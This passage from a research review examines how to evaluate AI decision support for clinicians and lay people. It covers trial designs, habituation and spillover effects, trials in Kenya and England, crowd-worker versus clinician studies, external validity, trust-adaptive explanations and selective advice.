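| Skilling | Use followed by removal against no use | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI needs to know the global effect, but a one-hour experiment measures something much closer to the immediate effect. Here it would overstate the lasting benefit threefold. In other cases it could understate the benefit, if doctors gradually learned when to trust the AI. Recruiting more participants would only make the estimate of the effect in the first hour more precise.

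Randomly showing the AI's advice for some of a doctor's patients and hiding it for others can also mislead, because advice about one patient can affect the doctor's decisions about others (spillover). Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates if doctors become too trusting, grow tired of alerts or slowly learn when the AI is reliable.

One proposed trial design assigns some doctors to have the AI throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop using it at different times. The staggered starts separate the AI's immediate effect from the effect of getting used to it, and the stops show what happens to doctors' own skills. The design assumes that the AI doesn't change during the trial and that doctors don't influence each other, neither of which is certain in a hospital.

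Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 of the 274 dealt with changes in users' behaviour. They used mathematics and simulation to compare study designs and showed that a single session can't reveal habituation, but they didn't measure how large it is among doctors.

### Better answers on written cases

Even a lasting improvement in decisions may not make patients healthier. Everett and colleagues' vignette trial, for example, measured only the quality of doctors' answers. Seventy American doctors, almost all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. Graders gave marks for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

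The AI-first group scored 85% and the human-first group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The gains were 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). The two groups' scores did not differ significantly overall, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

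The 75% was the human-first doctors' score on their first answers, before they saw the AI's, not the score of a separate control group. Some of their 6.8-point gain could therefore have come from having a second chance to think about the case. The AI-first comparison avoids this problem because it compares different doctors.

In the human-first design, doctors pasted their own answers into the AI before it responded. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answer when forming its own, but it apparently didn't always do so. In a later check of 58 cases, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 48% of human-first cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases.

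### The Kenyan primary care trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a related model on real patients in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care in these clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool called AI Consult.

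The tool used GPT-4o to read what the clinical officer typed into the patient's record. It gave advice and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern or red for a serious one. Clinical officers didn't have to ask for the advice and could ignore it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which ones had been in the AI group, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

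Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, this means the failure rate was roughly 23% lower with AI after adjustment, although the raw rate was slightly higher.

The estimate changed direction because the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. They had randomised clinical officers, so the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with many patients in the AI group had more failures regardless of who treated the patients, a benefit would not show in the raw rates. The adjustment is reasonable, but even the direction of the result depends on it.

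The panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of the notes (1.24 to 2.27). The University of Birmingham presents these results as better decision-making in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

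Clinical officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be only in the notes. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for fever (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55) or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure (0.85, 0.67 to 1.08). Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool at Penda, covered 39,849 visits and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. However, it didn't randomise clinicians in the same way or establish whether patients recovered better.

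The panel judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it examined, but clinical officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel worked from records, while the clinical officers had seen the patients, so some of these refusals may have been more justified than they appeared. Still, the main problem with red alerts seems to have been underreliance, which an experiment designed around wrong advice could easily miss.

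### Faster reports, same wait for a diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial in England tested a different use of AI, in which software looked for abnormalities in chest X-rays requested by general practitioners and moved suspicious ones to the front of the radiologists' queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues randomly switched this reordering on or off each day and analysed 93,326 X-rays (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). Radiologists had the AI's findings on all days, so the trial tested only the reordering.

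Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people, or 0.6% of X-rays, close to the rate of the rare disease in the worked example. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, and the ratio of average times was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16). The median time to a CT scan, the usual next test, was 53 days in both groups, with a ratio of 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02). Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

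Prioritisation did speed up the step it acted on. According to *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, from UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, the median time for a radiologist to report an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34. But 13 hours is only about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis, so the trial could not have detected the saving there even if every patient had kept all of it. The researchers had hoped that earlier reports would also speed up the later steps, but the intervals make a large effect unlikely.

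Woznitza blames the steps after the report, such as telling the patient and finding scan and clinic appointments. The health service's target is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the trial met it. A laboratory study of how quickly radiologists respond to an AI's flags would have measured the 13 hours accurately but would not have included the weeks of waiting.

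### What a null result on outcomes can show

A null result is most useful for the effects its confidence interval excludes. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The interval just excludes a halving but includes a 40% reduction, which many clinics would welcome. The failure rate without AI was the 2% they had planned for, although they suggest that failures were rarer than expected. The result is uncertain mainly because they planned for such a large effect.

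Smaller effects are quite likely when most patients recover anyway. If an AI corrected the decision for 10% of patients, and one in 20 of those corrections prevented a treatment failure, it would prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, which is also the trial's best estimate. Detecting a fall from 20 to 15 failures per 1,000 would take about 32,000 patients in total, according to the usual sample-size formula with the trial's allowance for patients who share a clinical officer.

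Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect an effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Their own trial recorded 14 such events with AI and 17 without, an odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. It therefore can't rule out that the AI nearly doubled the odds of these events. Unlike MASAI, the trial had no non-inferiority margin.

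A vignette study can be right about decisions even if a trial finds no effect on outcomes. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study may have reasoned better with the AI, just as the Kenyan clinical officers wrote better notes. Patients might still do no better if clinicians ignore the advice, if the treatment is unavailable, or if the illness would have cleared up within 14 days anyway. Wang and Baiocchi add that sound advice may be delivered in an unhelpful way. To find out which of these happened, researchers have to measure the steps between the advice and the outcome, as LungIMPACT did by timing the report, the scan and the diagnosis separately.

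## Which findings carry over from crowd workers to clinicians?

Developers also build medical AI for people who aren't clinicians, such as someone at home deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance. Crowd workers are the kind of people who will use such a system, so researchers who test it with them don't have to assume that they behave like doctors.

### When lay people are the intended users

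For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led to their choice.

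Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

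When given the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

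Useful information went missing at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them, since their final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations had. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

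The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This study had the right people, but the stakes and setting weren't real. Its participants weren't ill, and they read their symptoms on a page. A real patient might leave out even more, because nobody has written down the relevant facts for her, or she might describe her symptoms more carefully because she is frightened. The data date from autumn 2024. Newer models score higher on medical exams, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would get better results with them. A model that asked more questions might get some of the details that people leave out.

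The study is good evidence about the public but much weaker evidence about doctors. Participants had the most trouble knowing which symptoms to mention and which of the chatbot's suggestions to dismiss, and a doctor using the same chatbot would know both.

### Simulated users

Researchers sometimes replace the crowd workers too, by having a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own experiment, telling one model to act as the patient and consult another. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model, 300 in total.

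The simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the best action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did.

The simulation overestimated accuracy and barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing an action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average, and the margins of error were about as large as these estimates. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores showed no relationship. Models' scores on exam questions did not predict people's results any better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

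A researcher who used simulated users to learn about doctors would have to justify both using a language model in place of a lay person and using a lay person in place of a doctor.

### Four claims a crowd study can support

Whether a finding carries over to doctors depends on the exact claim. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide external validity into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Replacing doctors with crowd workers changes the population, and different stakes or settings change the context. A change of task is harder to classify because it usually alters both the advice people receive (the treatment) and what they do with it (the outcome).

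According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), Egami and Hartman also provide separate methods for generalising the size of an effect and its sign (positive or negative). For studies of AI advice, it helps to add two more claims: that an effect can occur at all, and that one design is better than another. The examples in the table come from the alien prescription task.

| Claim | What must also be true of clinicians | Example |
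|---|---|---|
| The effect can occur | Some clinicians show it in some cases | People in a hurry sometimes follow wrong advice |
| Direction | The average effect has the same sign | Time pressure increases overreliance on AI-first advice |
| Size | The average effect is about as large | It increases overreliance by 18 percentage points |
| Ranking of designs | The same design does better | Under time pressure, human-first advice causes less overreliance than AI-first advice |

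The ranking of two designs can reverse even if the direction of both effects carries over. Suppose one warning reduces overreliance by 10 points among lay people and another reduces it by 6. If the reductions among doctors are 2 and 5 points, both warnings still help, but a hospital that followed the crowd study would choose the less effective one. The ranking can also carry over when the effect sizes change. If doctors respond half as much to both warnings, the reductions are 5 and 3 points, and the first warning is still more effective.

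The studies of skin disease and chest X-rays suggest that some effects of AI advice occur in both lay people and clinicians, and in the same direction. Lay people and radiologists both followed wrong advice, and written explanations made wrong advice more harmful both for lay people judging moles and for doctors and students reading X-rays. The studies provide weaker evidence about which form of advice works best, and it remains unclear whether the same form is best for lay people and physicians.

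### Can researchers correct for the difference in people?

Survey researchers often have a sample that doesn't match the population they want to study, and they correct for this by reweighting. They divide people into groups, find the average result in each group, and combine the averages according to how common each group is in the target population:

predicted average = Σ E[Y | x, study] × P(x | target)

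The sum covers every group x. E[Y | x, study] is the average result among the study's participants in that group, and P(x | target) is the group's share of the target population.

Suppose a crowd study finds overreliance of 30% among people under 40 and 50% among older people. If 80% of the participants are under 40, the overall figure is 34%. If only 40% of a hospital's doctors are under 40, applying the same rates to them gives a prediction of 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50%, or 42%. This would be a good prediction if age were the only relevant difference between the crowd workers and the doctors.

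The method cannot adjust for medical training. Every doctor in the target population is trained, so the formula needs the average result among trained participants, and a study of lay people has no such participants. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, state more generally that the study must include every kind of person found in the target population. They point out that a study's data are consistent with any true average outside the range of conditions the study covers.

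Recruiting more lay people makes the estimates more precise only for lay people. Including a few clinicians adds little. If 6 of 300 participants are doctors, an estimate reweighted to represent clinicians depends entirely on those six.

Boyarsky and colleagues work on a similar problem in economics, predicting the effect of small loans in one country from trials in six others. Six trials are too few to separate the effects of all the ways the countries differ. The researchers therefore state how much each difference could plausibly matter and calculate the range of effects that would fit the evidence, rather than a single prediction.

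Suppose AI advice raises accuracy by 10 points among crowd workers online and by 4 points among doctors in a clinic. Both the people and the setting changed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much each contributed to the 6-point difference, or how much the advice would help doctors online.

A researcher can narrow this down if she assumes that neither change alone could shift the benefit by more than 5 points. The change of setting then accounts for at most 5 of the 6 points, so the change of people must account for at least 1 and, by assumption, at most 5. Doctors online would therefore gain between 5 and 9 points. With only the crowd study, the same assumption gives a range of 5 to 15 points for doctors online and 0 to 20 for doctors in a clinic.

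The range is only as reliable as its assumptions. The limit of 5 points doesn't come from the data, and the calculation also assumes that the effects of the two changes can be added together, so that moving to a clinic affects doctors and lay people equally. But to calculate the range, the researcher has to state how different she thinks doctors are, which she can avoid by only mentioning "limited generalisability" at the end of a paper. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range.

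### How accurate does the AI need to be?

The melanoma experiment can be used for a similar calculation. Xu and colleagues found that written explanations raised lay participants' accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a proportion a of cases, the average change is:

13.4 × a − 21.1 × (1 − a)

This equals zero when a is 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1), or about 0.61. On these figures, the advice improves accuracy if the AI is right more than 61% of the time. The break-even points for the other three forms of advice are between 61% and 63%.

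The study's AI was right five times for every time it was wrong, so its advice would harm clinicians on average only if they lost more than five times as much from a wrong prediction as they gained from a right one. Lay participants lost 1.6 times as much as they gained. If clinicians gained the same 13.4 points from right advice, they would have to lose 67 points from wrong advice to cancel the benefit.

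Specialists might gain much less from correct advice than lay people do. A dermatologist who classifies 95% of moles correctly on her own can gain at most 5 percentage points. If correct advice raised her accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by more than 15, the AI would make her less accurate overall. The direction of the effect found in lay people is therefore fairly likely to carry over to clinicians who find the task about as hard as lay people do, but much less likely to carry over to those who are already better at it than the AI.

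All of this assumes that people would use an AI in the same way whether it was more or less accurate, which is unlikely. In the extreme case, a lay participant would copy every prediction. She is right 69.7% of the time on her own, so copying would gain her 30.3 points when the AI was right and lose her 69.7 when it was wrong, provided her own accuracy was the same on both kinds of image. Her break-even point would be about 70%, because copying an AI only helps if it is more accurate than she is. If people instead learned to recognise the AI's mistakes, the break-even point would fall below 61%. If they followed all advice half as often, the gain and the loss would both halve, so the break-even point would not change, but the benefit at any given accuracy would be smaller.

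Reliance does change, because people can come to distrust an AI that makes early mistakes and, as in the alien experiment, can give more weight to advice they rarely receive. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, also found that crowd workers who received advice at random times were more likely to adopt it if they received it rarely, although the correlation was modest (−0.23). A break-even point of 61% is therefore a reasonable first estimate for an AI about as accurate as the one in the study, but a poor guide to how people would behave with an AI that was wrong in four cases out of ten.

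### Adjusting advice to the user's trust

Few researchers have tested the same idea on lay people and doctors. Srinivasan and Thomason did so in *Adjust for Trust* (2026), using a system that changes its advice according to how much the user trusts it. Lay participants with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two possible answers, and got 67% right on their own. Doctors recruited through Prolific read lists of symptoms for invented patients and chose each diagnosis from four possible conditions, and got 74% right.

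All participants completed 30 problems in a human-first design. A simulated AI gave its answer and a confidence level, the participant made a final choice, and the researchers then revealed the correct answer. After each problem, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Lay people showed the same pattern.

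Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to counteract it. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. They tested this in two experiments with lay participants, one where the AI's stated confidence was accurate and one where it was exaggerated, and in a third with doctors.

Across the three versions, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low. The reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Giving either kind of explanation on every problem worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

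Adjusting explanations to the user's trust helped both crowd workers and clinicians, and in both groups it worked better than always showing explanations. This is encouraging evidence that the direction of an effect and the ranking of methods can carry over, especially since the two groups did different tasks. If the results had differed, it would have been unclear whether medical training or the task was responsible. The effect sizes can't be compared for the same reason.

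However, each condition had only 20 doctors, and the main comparisons use only the moments when trust was low or high. The explanations could have affected which participants reached those moments. For example, if the explanations quickly reassured the participants who were easiest to persuade, the remaining moments of low trust would come from more stubborn participants. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which rarely happens in a clinic, and their trust might develop quite differently without this feedback.

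The researchers tested two other ideas only on lay people. A forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high, and the adjusted explanations still worked when a real language model replaced the simulated AI. The researchers couldn't find enough doctors on Prolific to repeat these tests, so it is unknown whether either result holds for clinicians.

### Showing advice on only some cases

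A system can also withhold advice that is likely to do harm. Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, who each estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to commit another crime or miss a court date if released before trial. All participants made their own estimate first. One group then saw an algorithm's estimate every time. Another group saw it only when a second model, trained on people's estimates from an earlier experiment, predicted that the algorithm would be more accurate than the participant.

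Selective advice produced better estimates than constant advice. Participants averaged 0.719 without advice, 0.770 with constant advice and 0.781 with selective advice, on a score that has a maximum of 1 and penalises large errors more heavily.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in a vignette study with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced its wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you".

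Wrong predictions reduced the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Hiding them raised it to 55%. The table compares the types of error in the two studies. In one study, a false negative was a defendant who broke the terms of release after a participant had rated the risk at 30% or less; in the other, it was a patient who didn't receive a treatment they needed.

| Group | False positives | False negatives |
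|---|---|---|
| Lay people, no advice | 53% | 36% |
| Lay people, constant advice | 38% | 42% |
| Lay people, selective advice | 23% | 51% |
| Clinicians, no AI | 40% | 31% |
| Clinicians, wrong predictions shown | 55% | 41% |
| Clinicians, wrong predictions hidden | 41% | 42% |

False negatives rose in both studies, but probably for different reasons, so the shared direction may not mean that the effect carried over. In the lay study, participants had already given their estimate when the system decided whether to show advice, and if it showed none, that estimate became final. Hiding the advice on a case therefore couldn't change the decision on that case. The clinicians saw the message before they decided, next to the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions. Some may have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed that it didn't mean this.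 To find out whether lay people make the same mistake, researchers would have to show them the same message at the same point.

Both results also depend on how the studies were designed. Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to hide using the patients' known diagnoses. A hospital would have to estimate which predictions were wrong before the diagnoses were known, so it would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones than the study did. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the change.

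The increase in false negatives matters for the ranking of designs because the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. About 326 in every 1,000 defendants in the lay study had broken the terms of their release. At the rates in the table, selective advice would prevent about 200 false positives per 1,000 defendants compared with no advice, but add about 50 false negatives. Selective advice is better than no advice if the two errors are equally bad, and worse if a false negative is more than about four times as bad as a false positive. In medicine, a missed disease may easily be that much worse than a false alarm. A cut-off other than 30% would change these numbers, but a hospital still couldn't decide which design to prefer from the lay study's accuracy ranking alone.

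Jabbour and colleagues also compared physicians with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training. Seeing wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 10 points among the physicians and by 18 points among the others. When the AI hid its wrong predictions, false negatives rose by about the same amount in both groups (11 and 10 points). Experience with AI seemed to matter more. False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. If the pattern is real, lay people may respond to hidden predictions much like clinicians who haven't used AI, but the resemblance will fade as more clinicians get used to it.

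### Risk scores for a judge

Judges' real decisions can be compared with those of crowd workers. American judges often see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen ran crowd experiments on this decision, and Noti and Chen later used the same data, defendants and procedure.

In Green and Chen's experiments, the algorithm made people's estimates more accurate, but people with the algorithm still did far worse than the algorithm alone. Noti and Chen looked again at the version in which people made their own estimate first. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, the person's estimate got worse after they saw the algorithm's.

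One of the crowd results only partly replicated among crowd workers. Green and Chen found, on two measures, that people responded to the algorithm differently depending on the defendant's race. When Noti and Chen repeated the best-performing condition, they found this difference on only one of the two measures. A researcher should probably check that a finding holds in a second crowd before asking whether it holds for judges.

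Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a field trial that randomized whether a judge saw each real defendant's risk score. In their preliminary data, seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This result can be consistent with the crowd experiments because the two kinds of study measured different things. Crowd workers estimated a probability, so a change from 20% to 30% counted as an effect of the algorithm. But a judge who would release the defendant at either level of risk makes the same decision with or without the score.

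The judge also had years of experience, responsibility for the result, and more information than the few facts crowd workers saw. Any of these could explain a smaller effect. The trial provides good evidence about that judge's decisions, but with only one judge, it can't show how much judges differ. An experiment with a thousand participants can at least show how much lay people differ.

Spillover was also possible in the trial, because the same judge decided cases with and without the score. According to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai and colleagues tested for spillover and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have missed it. The crowd experiments could avoid spillover by assigning each person to a single condition.

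### Experiments as tests of a theory

Some psychologists would object that many experiments shouldn't be judged by whether their findings carry over. Mook (1983), in *In Defense of External Invalidity*, argued that researchers often run an artificial experiment to test a theory, not to predict what people will do elsewhere. One of his examples was Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a soft cloth model instead of a wire one that gave milk. Wild monkeys don't encounter such models, but the result still counted against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, because that theory should hold in the laboratory too.

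*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes a similar view from economics, that internal validity (whether the experiment shows what caused the result) may matter most for testing a theory, and external validity for finding regularities in behaviour. Noti and Chen defend their use of crowd workers in much the same way, as useful for isolating tendencies that researchers can then look for in practice.

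Experiments on crowd workers can refute claims that are meant to apply to everyone. For example, engineers who simulate systems that hide some of their advice usually assume that people will then decide as if they had never had an AI. If crowd workers behaved differently, that would refute the assumption as a general rule, whatever clinicians do. But it wouldn't show whether clinicians make more false negatives or more false positives when advice is missing, which a hospital would need to know before installing such a system.

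A theory tested on crowd workers can also apply to clinicians when the size of the effects differs. The maze experiments supported the theory that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from being right. It implies that a radiologist will overrely less on an AI if checking becomes easier. Under the same theory, ten years of reading scans could reduce her overreliance, because she can spot a mistake at a glance, or increase it, because the AI has nearly always agreed with her and checking seems less worthwhile. Only a study of experienced radiologists can show which is closer to the truth.
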